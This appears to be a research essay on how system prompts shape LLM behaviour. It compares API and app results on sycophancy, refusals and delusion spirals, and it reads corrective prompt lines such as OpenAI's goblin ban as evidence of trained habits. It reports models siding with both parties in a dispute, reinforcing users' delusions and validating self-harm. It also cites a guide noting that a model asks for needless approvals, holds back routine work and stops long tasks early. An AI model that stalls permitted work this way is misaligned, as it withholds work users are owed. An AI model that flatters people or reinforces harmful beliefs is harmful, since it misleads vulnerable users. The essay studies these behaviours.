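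Translating a test is another change that arguably shouldn't affect the results. *The Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that all the models it covers leaned left on the Political Compass Test, but that translating the test brought out stronger stereotypes than persona prompts did.

The form of the question can matter even more. Most of the models in Timoneda's experiment would not take a side on abortion in conversation, but questionnaires usually require an answer. Timoneda also cites work by Joel Barmettler, who found that most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A stable questionnaire score might therefore be a poor guide to what a model would recommend in a particular case.

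The evidence suggests that large commercial models have stable defaults. The inferred-auditor study found much the same lean for academics, students and retirees, and repeated questions usually got the same answer. In the consumer apps, the judgments of most of Vasilyev's configurations changed less over 25 days than they differed from another company's on the same day. Bućan and colleagues found limits on combined personas, which also suggests that training constrains which positions a prompt can produce.

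These defaults are not equally firm. Most of the models kept their position on climate change when the user disagreed, but GPT-5.5's answer on abortion differed by more than three points between the most liberal and most conservative users. These tests challenged the models only with a user's stated views and some pressure. A system prompt that told the model to play a climate skeptic might well change even the firm positions.

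AI assistants' left lean on American policy questions held across the nonpartisan askers that Törnberg and Schimmel tried, so it can count as a trained disposition for those askers. It did not hold for askers who called themselves conservative Republicans, and nobody has yet shown how far it holds across the prompts that businesses write.

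## Does adding the known prompt to an API call reproduce the consumer product?

Adding a consumer app's known system prompt to an API call does not reliably reproduce the app's behavior. In the most careful test so far, adding copies of the companies' prompts made API answers about as variable as the apps' answers, but on average did not bring their accuracy closer to that of the apps.

The method would be useful if it worked, because researchers can run thousands of questions cheaply through an API, while testing an app usually means automating a web browser or copying text by hand. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs rather than the apps most people use.

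### Seven apps and their APIs

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Jennifer Wang, Baumann, Ho and Koyejo of Stanford University tested two ChatGPT systems, three Claude systems and two Gemini systems. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions to each system's web app and to the closest matching API model, five times each. The nine benchmarks included tests of school science, arithmetic, common sense, factual knowledge, social stereotypes and sycophancy.

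A program opened a new chat for each question, selected the model and typed the question in. It waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question through the apps and APIs within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to affect only the apps or only the APIs. The researchers used fresh browser profiles, turned off memory and chat history, and disabled web search and other tools. They couldn't turn off Gemini's search, so they began every Gemini question, in both the app and the API, with a request not to use it. The same software then scored both sets of answers.

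The paper's appendix describes a different procedure for the stereotype benchmark, in which the main app runs put all 200 questions through one session, so earlier questions could have affected later answers. When the researchers repeated the test on two systems with separate chats, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so sharing a session probably mattered little.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the APIs than in the apps. All seven systems scored higher through the APIs, with differences ranging from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Repeated attempts at the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the APIs and 94.8% of the time in the apps.

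Individual results varied far more than these averages suggest. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app on a test of what a missing word refers to, but GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in the app on tests of stereotypes and sentence completion.

The sycophancy benchmark accounts for much of the average gap. It uses pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides, and a model fails a pair if it tells both posters that they are not at fault. The seven systems passed 79.1% of pairs through the APIs and 67.2% in the apps. Without this benchmark, the average gap would be about 2.4 points.

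### What the added prompts changed

The Stanford researchers then added circulated copies of the system prompts to API calls for five of the systems. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the apps' 94.8%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

Similar consistency is weak evidence that two systems behave alike. If a model gets a question right with probability $p$, the chance that two independent attempts are both right or both wrong is

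$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This is 0.82 when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, so a model that usually gets a question right can be exactly as consistent as one that usually gets it wrong.

On average, adding the prompts did not bring the API's accuracy meaningfully closer to that of the apps. The researchers report that the mean absolute gap, which ignores whether the API or the app scored higher, fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. A plain average of the 45 gaps in their detailed results rises from 3.8 to 4.2 points, so they must have calculated their figures another way.

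That doesn't mean that the prompts had no effect. The gap narrowed in 28 of the 45 combinations of system and benchmark and widened in 17. On sentence completion, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% through the API and 91.3% in the app, but only 63.0% through the API with the copied prompt. The sycophancy results show how differently the same procedure can turn out:

| System | API, no added prompt | API with circulated prompt | App |
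|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 44.1% | 33.2% |

The figures are the share of pairs in which the system sided with both posters. Someone who tested only GPT 5.4 Thinking could reasonably conclude that the system prompt explains the app's extra sycophancy. With Gemini, adding the prompt moved the API result toward the app's but overshot it. With Opus, it made the API model less sycophantic, although the app is more sycophantic than the API. Either the copy of the prompt lacked the text that matters, or something else in the Claude app has a strong effect in the opposite direction.

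### What could explain the remaining gap

Let $Y(s, \theta, r)$ be a system's score with system prompt $s$, weights $\theta$ and other conditions $r$, such as sampling settings, filters and the rules that send a question to one model or another. After a researcher adds a copied prompt, the remaining gap is

$$G = Y(s_{\text{app}}, \theta_{\text{app}}, r_{\text{app}}) - Y(s_{\text{copy}}, \theta_{\text{API}}, r_{\text{API}}).$$

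All three inputs may differ between the two terms, so $G$ can't be divided among them without further experiments. Even if the gap is zero, the inputs may still differ, since two differences could cancel out.

The copied prompts may well explain some of the remaining gap between the API and the consumer product. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that the prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The prompts may also have come from chats with different features switched on. The experiment tested only those texts, and a complete, current prompt might have closed more of the gap.

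The app and the API may also use different weights. The researchers matched each app to an API model using documentation and product names, but companies don't generally reveal which checkpoint produced a reply in an app. If the app ran a smaller or newer version, even an exact copy of the prompt could not have reproduced its answers.

Sampling settings seem a less likely cause. The researchers varied them for four models on two benchmarks and found no significant change in accuracy in any of eight comparisons. Changing how much the models reasoned made a significant difference in only one of eight comparisons. These tests used three runs per setting, so they could have missed small effects. They also did not include sycophancy, where the gap was largest.

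Differences between accounts also seem unlikely to explain much, because three accounts with the same subscription had similar accuracy on the stereotype benchmark for each of the four systems tested. But the researchers could not see whether the apps filtered answers or redirected some questions, so both explanations remain possible.

Researchers could check part of their method by building a chat app around an open-weight model, with a prompt they wrote themselves. If scores were lower when browser automation typed the questions into the app than when researchers queried the model directly with the same prompt, the automation would be the cause. If the scores matched, hidden differences in the commercial apps would become a more likely cause of the gaps.

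### Sycophancy in other comparisons

Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They used pairs of opposing posts, as well as posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They scored whether a model validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing. Across all the measures, sycophantic responses were more common in the app than through the API for ChatGPT (82% vs. 64%), Claude (64% vs. 45%) and Gemini (57% vs. 47%), but less common in the app for DeepSeek (61% vs. 68%).

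DeepSeek showed a much larger reversal than its average suggests, siding with both posters in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43.0% in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may have played a part, but culture alone doesn't explain the gap well because the same company runs both the API and the app. The experiment did not test the API with the app's prompt added, so it can't show whether the prompt caused the difference.

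Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT-5.3 sided with both posters 24 points more often in the app than through the API, while the Stanford researchers found that GPT 5.3 Instant did so 3 points less often. Both teams took their pairs from the same benchmark. The Stanford team used 100 pairs and Klem and Peters used 1,000, but chance is unlikely to explain a 27-point difference. OpenAI could have changed the app or the API model between the two tests, or treated the teams' accounts differently. Both teams found that Claude and Gemini sided with both posters more often in the apps than through the API.

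#### Long conversations about delusions

Short questions may not reveal behavior that develops over many turns. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through an API service and half on the ChatGPT website. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

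| Average strength per turn | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| GPT-4o, helpful behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, harmful behaviors | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5, helpful behaviors | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved far worse through the API than on the website, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. The gap in GPT-5's harmful behavior is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so it may be due to chance. The graders agreed only moderately with each other, but GPT-4o's large difference appeared whether people or an AI model did the grading.

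OpenAI's documentation described the GPT-5 API model as the version then used in ChatGPT. That makes different weights a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out. The website could also have added a system prompt or redirected sensitive conversations to another model. Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through OpenRouter, where an earlier scan had found altered templates and hidden prompts at some access points, so the API model might also have received unexpected text.

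The difference between GPT-4o's two versions shrank as the conversations went on, and after about 15 turns both were reinforcing delusions and escalating to a similar degree. The system prompt's influence may have weakened as the conversations grew, though the simulated user's increasingly extreme messages could also have overwhelmed other safeguards. A researcher trying to reproduce ChatGPT with a copied prompt would need to compare whole conversations as well as opening replies.

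Results for the API model also changed over time, although the model's name stayed the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another project's August results on the same 14 opening messages. Harmful behaviors had outweighed helpful ones about tenfold in August, but helpful ones were well ahead by October.

### Refusals, pseudoscience and questionnaires

For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025. They report that the web apps moderate content more strictly than the APIs, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the judge:

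| Judge | Gemini: app stricter / API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter / API stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

The human annotators, who also wrote the paper and made their decisions together, found a net difference of only two statements in 100 for each company. With Claude Haiku as the annotator, the net difference for ChatGPT was 73. The researchers also began each test with a line calling the model an expert at responding to statements, which they put in the system prompt on the API but in the user's message on the web. This could account for some of the difference, since the position of a text can change a model's output.

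The differences in answer length are harder to dispute. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters in the app and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's averaged 1,746 in the app and 2,333 through the API. Measuring length through the API would therefore have underestimated it for ChatGPT's app and overestimated it for Gemini's.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) gives an example of how quickly a model's API and web answers can diverge. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored a pseudo-scientific claim similarly through the API (74.8) and on the web (71.7). In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web average had dropped to 5.5. The gap also varied between companies. GPT-4.1 rated the claim 22 points higher through the API, while Gemini 3 Pro rated it 21 points higher on the web.

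Models may also show different psychological profiles on questionnaires through the API than in the app, but the evidence is weak. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models. For seven of the models, they also had answers from the apps, which showed more hostility and aggression than the API answers.

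The app answers came from 15 volunteers' personal accounts, and the apps had memory, so information about the volunteers could have influenced the results. The researchers also used different instructions, telling models on the API to give the first answer that came to mind but asking in the apps for an accurate answer that matched the model's state. Adding a company's general prompt to the API call would not reproduce the volunteers' histories or the instructions used in the apps.

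The researchers also report a correlation of 0.63 between users' scores and those of their chatbots. The chatbots may have adapted to their users. But many people and models may score high on the same scales, so a fairer test would also compare each user with somebody else's chatbot.

### What API evidence can support

API evidence is enough to support a claim about the API model if the researcher states the date and settings. Like the empty-prompt tests described earlier, it can also show that a behavior doesn't depend on a product's default prompt. To conclude the same about the model in the app, the researcher has to assume that its weights are the same or very similar.

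Large differences in ability probably carry over to the apps. On the Stanford test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the seven systems ranked almost identically through the API and the app, with a correlation of 0.96. On a test of academic subjects, where the API scores all fell between about 93% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. An API ranking is therefore reasonable evidence of a large gap in knowledge between two products, but not of a two-point gap.

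API results don't reliably show how often an app flatters people, refuses requests or encourages delusions. No standard correction can fix this, because the difference between API and app results changes direction across models, behaviors and dates. A low rate through the API is especially weak evidence of a low rate in the app. Gemini 3 Flash Fast sided with both posters in 14.2% of pairs through the API, but more than twice as often in the app.

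A researcher can change one line of the prompt in an API call and measure the effect on the API model, but the app may have other instructions that strengthen or cancel that effect. Evidence from the app itself, such as answers collected just before and after a dated revision to the prompt, supports claims about the product much better.

Instead of running every question in the app, researchers could ask a sample of 400 questions once by each route and compare the rates of a given behavior. If the model opened with praise in 60% of API replies and 70% of app replies, the gap would be about three standard errors, too large to dismiss as chance. If the rates were close, the API would be a reasonable substitute for similar questions, at least until the company changed the app or the model.

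## What do corrective instructions reveal about a model's trained habits?

A corrective instruction is a line in a prompt that tells the model to stop or reduce a specific habit. Companies have little reason to forbid something a model never does, so outsiders often treat these lines as clues to the habits a model learned in training. Writing about Claude 4, Willison suggested that a system prompt can often be read as a record of what the model did before its maker told it to stop.

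### OpenAI and the goblins

OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, are an unusually clear example. They forbid the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless the user's question clearly requires it. The ban appears twice, according to Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins*. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* interpreted the ban as a correction for a habit of the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirms this and explains how the habit arose.

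The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%.

The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which it applied through a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful, wise mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world, and the passages OpenAI quotes don't mention goblins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

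Those figures alone don't show that training was involved. The prompt alone might have made the model whimsical, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used Codex to compare replies the model had produced during reinforcement learning, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against replies to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with either word higher. Differences between users can't explain that result, because the tasks were the same.

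### How a prompted style became a trained habit

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the same weights produce replies under every other prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 100 to 300 in 10,000 replies, the rate without it might have gone from 2 to 6.

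Later training could then strengthen the habit in a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies happen to contain a goblin.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the replies it produces during training.
4. The company uses some of those replies for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies.
5. The model mentions goblins even more readily.

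OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, the other creatures named in the Codex ban. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. As in context distillation, behavior that began under a prompt ended up in the weights, but here nobody had intended it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, so much of that model's habit came from the prompt. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is good evidence of a trained habit, though it doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward was the only source. A stricter test would be to train a second copy of the model without that reward, but OpenAI did not report one.

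OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. A ban in the prompt was the quick remedy because it needed no further training.

Outsiders correctly guessed the habit from the ban, but they couldn't infer its cause, because the ban didn't mention a personality option that OpenAI had already withdrawn from a different product.

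### "Genuinely" and "honestly" in Claude's prompts

Claude's published prompts contain similar lines about verbal habits. Fable 5.1's prompt includes an instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", because such words can make a speaker seem disingenuous. Breunig calls this a "hot fix", a quick repair to a product already in use or about to launch. He suggests that either the habit was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or someone reported it too late.

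The line has come and gone:

| Model | Date of prompt | Line against "genuinely" and "honestly" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Yes, with a reason |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Yes, with a reason |

Willison presumed that Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7 because the new model no longer had the habit. If so, the habit later came back, which is how Breunig interprets the line's return in Opus 5. But Anthropic could also have removed the line too early and restored it when people complained, and the dates fit both explanations. The prompt isn't the only evidence of the habit, since Willison described the overuse of these words as a common complaint about Claude.

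Revisions for a single model are easier to interpret. In October, Anthropic added a sentence to the Opus 5 prompt against "mannered devices", including asides between dashes, "not X, but Y" constructions and the phrase "honest caveat". The model had been public since July, so Anthropic was probably responding to how it wrote. The July prompt already discouraged the word "honestly". If Opus 5 then used "honest caveat" instead, the July instruction may have removed the word without removing the tendency behind it.

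#### Bullet points

A corrective instruction can also produce a new fault. Fable 5's prompt required the model to write reports, documents and explanations in prose without bullet points unless the user asked for a list. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Anthropic allows lists whenever they make complicated content clearer, but tells the model not to use formatting in friendly or emotional chats, where it can seem too formal.

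Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He partly blames the old rule against bullets. That is plausible for Fable 5, since a model that tends to write lists but is told not to use bullets could easily produce such paragraphs.

The explanation fits Opus 5 less well. Its published prompt of 24 July already allowed lists when they helped clarity, and contained no general ban. If Opus 5 writes the same way, the more likely cause is its training or an unpublished part of the prompt. In October, Anthropic added a preference for short, direct sentences over "compressed or clever phrasing", apparently because it had noticed something similar.

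### Habits that Anthropic describes directly

Sometimes a developer discloses the habit that an instruction is meant to correct. The Fable 5.1 prompt forbids the model to tell someone that self-harm works or helps, even if the person claims that it does. Breunig guessed that Anthropic had also trained the model to avoid this and was using the prompt to reinforce the training. In its September system card, Anthropic reported that the underlying model tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. The company added the line before launch to correct this, and it partly worked.

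The habit existed before the line was added to the prompt, so a new instruction can address an old habit. In June, Anthropic reported that the habit had persisted from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 at a similar rate, and that prompt changes affected it less than they affected some other faults.

A corrective instruction can also remain in a prompt after the habit it targets has weakened. Mythos 5 often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. Mythos 5.1 did this less often even without the app's prompt, but the Fable 5.1 prompt still forbids it and gives drawing red lines on the skin as an example. Such a specific example strongly suggests that the prompt's author had seen the behavior, but it doesn't show how common the behavior still is.

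Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, describes other habits:

- On long tasks, the model sometimes stops before it has finished. It may list the remaining work, offer to continue, or give up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at lower effort settings.
- It can start more subagents, which are extra copies that work on parts of a task, than the job needs.
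- It may ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work.
- In code, it may repeat something that already exists, or report a nearby problem without fixing it.

Anthropic describes the model's habits directly in its guide for developers who write their own prompts. This is stronger evidence than a line in a prompt, from which readers have to infer the behavior. The Claude app's default prompt is probably not the cause of these habits, since the guide's readers don't use it. But the guide doesn't give rates for the habits, and some may depend on the developer's instructions. Anthropic's suggested remedies include removing lines from developers' prompts as well as adding them.

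The guide provides text that developers can paste into the system prompt to correct early stopping. If many developers use it, people who extract prompts from unrelated products will find nearly the same correction in each. These matching corrections would come from one company's advice about one model, so they shouldn't count as independent observations.

The guide also reports that, at medium effort and above, telling the model to answer directly did not stop it from thinking first. Companies have little reason to keep an instruction that doesn't work, so corrections for some of the most stubborn habits may be missing from prompts.

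### Other reasons for a line

Many prohibitions don't correct a habit. One example is Fable 5.1's rule against reproducing song lyrics, which Willison links to a lawsuit by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell over training on databases of lyrics.

The rule covers a chorus, the last lines of a song, a melody written out note by note, and lyrics that a user pastes in one line at a time and claims to have written. After one refusal, the model must also refuse narrower or reworded versions of the request. This detail could come from real conversations in which users got around an earlier rule, but a careful lawyer could also have imagined the same tricks.

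The lawsuit may not fully explain the rule, since it gave Anthropic the same reason to add the rule to Opus 5. Anthropic revised that model's published prompt twice in the following months without adding it. Perhaps an unpublished block covers lyrics for Opus 5, or perhaps Fable 5.1 reproduces them more readily. In either case, the rule mainly concerns what the model does when someone asks for lyrics, whereas "honestly" and goblins appear without anyone asking for them.

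Some lines express a policy, possibly including the one about rude users that Willison found in three models' prompts. All three models might have apologized too much, but a company-wide decision about how Claude should respond would explain the shared line at least as well.

Other instructions are precautions or fill gaps in the model's knowledge. Willison thinks the model is allowed to refuse one-word answers on controversial topics so that people can't force a "yes" or "no" and post a screenshot. Opus 4.6's prompt stated that Donald Trump was president. Willison explains that without this line, the model could combine its outdated knowledge with Trump's false claim to have won in 2020, and deny that he was in office. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which had a later knowledge cutoff.

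An instruction may also be left over from an older model. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, earlier Claude models sometimes needed instructions repeated, so the company's prompts repeated them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to reconsider which of their instructions are still necessary. Old instructions can also make results worse. Breunig describes how Mike Taylor, a reviewer, got terrible slides from Fable 5 with his existing instructions and much better ones after deleting a good part of them.

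### How much should one line count?

Bayes' rule shows how these other reasons weaken the inference. Let $H$ mean that a model has a certain habit and $L$ that its prompt contains a line against it. Then

$$P(H \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(L \mid H)\,P(H) + P(L \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a researcher lists 1,000 possible habits and expects the model to have 100 of them, a prior probability of 10%. The company writes an instruction against 30% of the habits the model has and 2% of those it doesn't have.

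| | Habits with a line | Habits without a line |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the habit (100) | 30 | 70 |
| Model doesn't have it (900) | 18 | 882 |

Of the 48 lines, 30 concern real habits, so the probability that a given line does is 62.5%. One line has raised the researcher's estimate from 10% to 62.5%.

Now suppose that lawsuits, policies, precautions and old text raise the 2% to 20%. The company then writes 180 lines about habits the model doesn't have, and the probability falls to 30/210, or about 14%, so reading the line barely changes the researcher's estimate.

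The right figure for $P(L \mid \neg H)$ depends on the line. Many companies would include a rule about copyright whatever their model did, but hardly any would ban goblins without a reason. Even if a researcher gave a goblin habit a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and thought a company without the problem would write such a ban 1 time in 10,000, the line would raise the probability of the habit to about 75%. Odd, specific lines about style are therefore much better evidence of a trained habit than general rules about safety or law.

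The absence of a line is weak evidence in both cases. In the table, 70 of the 952 habits without a line are real, so a missing line lowers the estimated chance that a habit is real only from 10% to about 7%. The goblin case may be an example. Random Chaos, summarizing a report by Ars Technica, notes that the prompts for earlier models in the same Codex file don't contain the ban. If these include the prompts for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4, they show that a model can have a measurable habit before its prompt has a line against it.

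### Removing the line

The decisive test is to remove the instruction and count how often the behavior appears. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes a command that copies GPT-5.5's instructions, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. The command deletes whole lines, so a tester should first check that they contain nothing else important.

A tester could then run the same tasks with both versions and compare the results:

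| Replies with a goblin, with the line (invented) | Without the line (invented) | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 in 1,000 | The model has the habit, and the line suppresses it |
| 38 in 1,000 | 40 in 1,000 | The model has the habit, but the line has little effect |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0 in 1,000 | The habit is absent or very rare in these tasks |
| 12 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | The line itself brings goblins up |

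Detecting a rare habit requires testing many replies. If a model mentions goblins in 1 of every 1,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of including no mention of them. With 3,000 replies, the chance falls to about 5%.

OpenAI did not report how often GPT-5.5 mentions goblins in Codex with and without the ban. Anyone with the command could measure this, but the result would apply only to coding tasks under the rest of the Codex prompt. The tester would also have to find the habit under a wider range of prompts before calling it a trained disposition.

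A researcher could measure how the sentence about "genuinely" and "honestly" affects Claude in the API by sending Anthropic's published prompt once in full and once without that sentence. The result might not match how Claude behaves in the app, for the reasons described in the previous section.

Anthropic has tested its models in conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, to get a clearer view of "the model's underlying tendencies". Its system cards also compare the API without a system prompt to the app's full prompt. In long conversations on these topics, Anthropic judged Fable 5.1's behavior appropriate 60% of the time without the prompt and 94% with it. This is good evidence that the prompt as a whole makes up for a weakness, but it can't show how much the new line about self-harm contributed, because the prompt contains many other instructions on the subject.

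### Habits that come from a prompt's own examples

Prompts can create habits as well as suppress them. Anthropic included an example in Fable 5.1's prompt to show the model how to refuse to draw a protected character. In it, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model recognizes Sonic, declines to draw him, and offers an original character instead, a grinning axolotl on a skateboard with a comet's tail.

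Willison typed in the parent's exact request from the example and got almost the same reply, including the skateboarding axolotl. He wondered whether Fable 5.1 would now be slightly more likely to mention axolotls in general, but one conversation that repeats the example's request can't show that.

A better test would ask for banners with other famous characters, using three versions of the prompt: one with the axolotl example, one with a heron instead, and one with no example. If the banners featured axolotls with the first version and herons with the second, the example would be the cause. An outsider who hadn't seen the prompt might easily conclude that training had given the model a tendency to include axolotls.

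Such effects may be one reason to use fewer examples. The Decoder quotes Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic as saying that examples "tend to constrain" the Fable 5 generation of models because the models are more imaginative than the examples.

The wording of a prompt might have a similar influence. The Opus 5 prompt discourages asides between dashes but contains several, and the Fable 5.1 prompt uses "genuinely" in its instructions about people who have had bad experiences with crisis services. A model that imitates the style of its prompt could pick up the habits the prompt tells it to avoid. Rewriting the Opus 5 passages without the dashes, while keeping their meaning, would show whether this happens.

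If the axolotl comes only from the example, it should disappear as soon as Anthropic deletes the example. But if the company used replies from the app to train a later model, axolotls could enter the weights much as OpenAI's goblins did, and deleting the example would no longer be enough.

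## How do facts in the prompt distort tests of self-knowledge?

A system prompt can contain the answers to questions that researchers use to test a model's self-knowledge. If Claude Opus 5 gives its name correctly in Anthropic's app, it may just be repeating the first fact in its prompt.

### Three sources of a correct answer

A model can get a question about itself right in at least three ways:

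- **Reading.** The answer is in the model's input, such as the system prompt or an earlier message.
- **Recall.** The model learned the answer in training, perhaps from example conversations in which an assistant gives its name.
- **Self-access.** The model draws on its own internal states or tendencies, which another model with the same information could not do.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, similarly distinguish between cues in the prompt, general knowledge of how language models behave, and internal access. Their benchmark scores an answer by whether it matches the model's behavior, regardless of where the answer came from. That is reasonable for measuring how accurate self-reports are, but a test of introspection has to rule out answers drawn from the prompt or from general knowledge.

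Some questions can't test self-access. A model can't work out today's date by examining its own activations. A product name is a label the company chose, so a model has to read it or learn it.

### What Claude's prompts supply

The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 contains answers, or partial answers, to many common self-knowledge questions:

| Question | What the prompt contains | How it distorts the test |
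|---|---|---|
| Which model are you? | The name Claude Opus 5 | The model can be right without a trained identity |
| What is the newest Claude model? | A list of current models | The answer changes whenever Anthropic edits the list |
| When does your knowledge end? | The end of May 2026 | The model can repeat the date whatever it knows about May |
| What is today's date? | The current date and time | The model doesn't have to estimate |
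| What features do you have? | A list of settings, such as web search and memory | A listed feature may be switched off |
| What are you like? | Descriptions of Claude's character | The model can paraphrase them |

The list of models in the prompt is a clear example because Anthropic changed it while the model kept its name. In July, the list gave Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the most recent models. By 9 November, it included Fable 5.2, which came out that day. Opus 5 could not have learned that name in its original training, so if it then named Fable 5.2 in the app, the name must have come from the prompt or search results, unless Anthropic had also updated the weights.

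A stated knowledge cutoff is easy to copy and can be wrong. In *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes a model labeled Claude that gave its cutoff as April 2024. The model said it didn't know the result of that year's US presidential election, then gave the exact electoral vote count in the same reply. This is one person's report, but it shows why researchers should ask models about dated events, month by month, instead of their cutoff.

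The descriptions of character are harder to deal with. Anthropic writes many of its instructions as statements of fact, such as that Claude "defaults to helping", "is intellectually curious" and "is honest by default". When someone asks Opus 5 to describe itself, it can base its answer on these lines. The answer may be accurate, since Anthropic could have trained the same traits into the model, but it isn't independent evidence of them.

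The question "What are you told to do?" has the opposite problem. The model should answer it by reading the prompt, but it may recite an old rule that it learned in training. This is one reason to doubt the unpublished rules that Fable 5.1 described to Willison. A tester who controls the prompt can check for this by adding an arbitrary rule, such as one about watering office plants, and seeing whether the model reports the rule only when the prompt contains it.

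### The notice about the June suspension

One passage in the Opus 5 prompt describes events from after the model's training data ended. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted those controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Willison (2026) describes the passage as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about these events.

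Suppose a tester turns off web search, asks Opus 5 about the suspension and gets an accurate account. The notice in the prompt is the simpler explanation, but the tester might instead conclude that the training data runs past May.

In the notice, Anthropic also explains that the events came after the training data ended, so Claude "knows about them only from this notice". If the tester asks Opus 5 how it knows about the suspension, it can correctly reply that it read about it in its prompt. The model would then seem to have an impressive form of self-knowledge, the ability to tell what it has read from what it learned in training, even though the prompt supplied the answer.

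In a better test, the tester would delete that sentence and keep the rest of the notice. They could also add some less familiar events from before May and ask the model which ones it would have known about without the notice. They would have to remove the stated cutoff too, because otherwise the model could sort the events by comparing dates.

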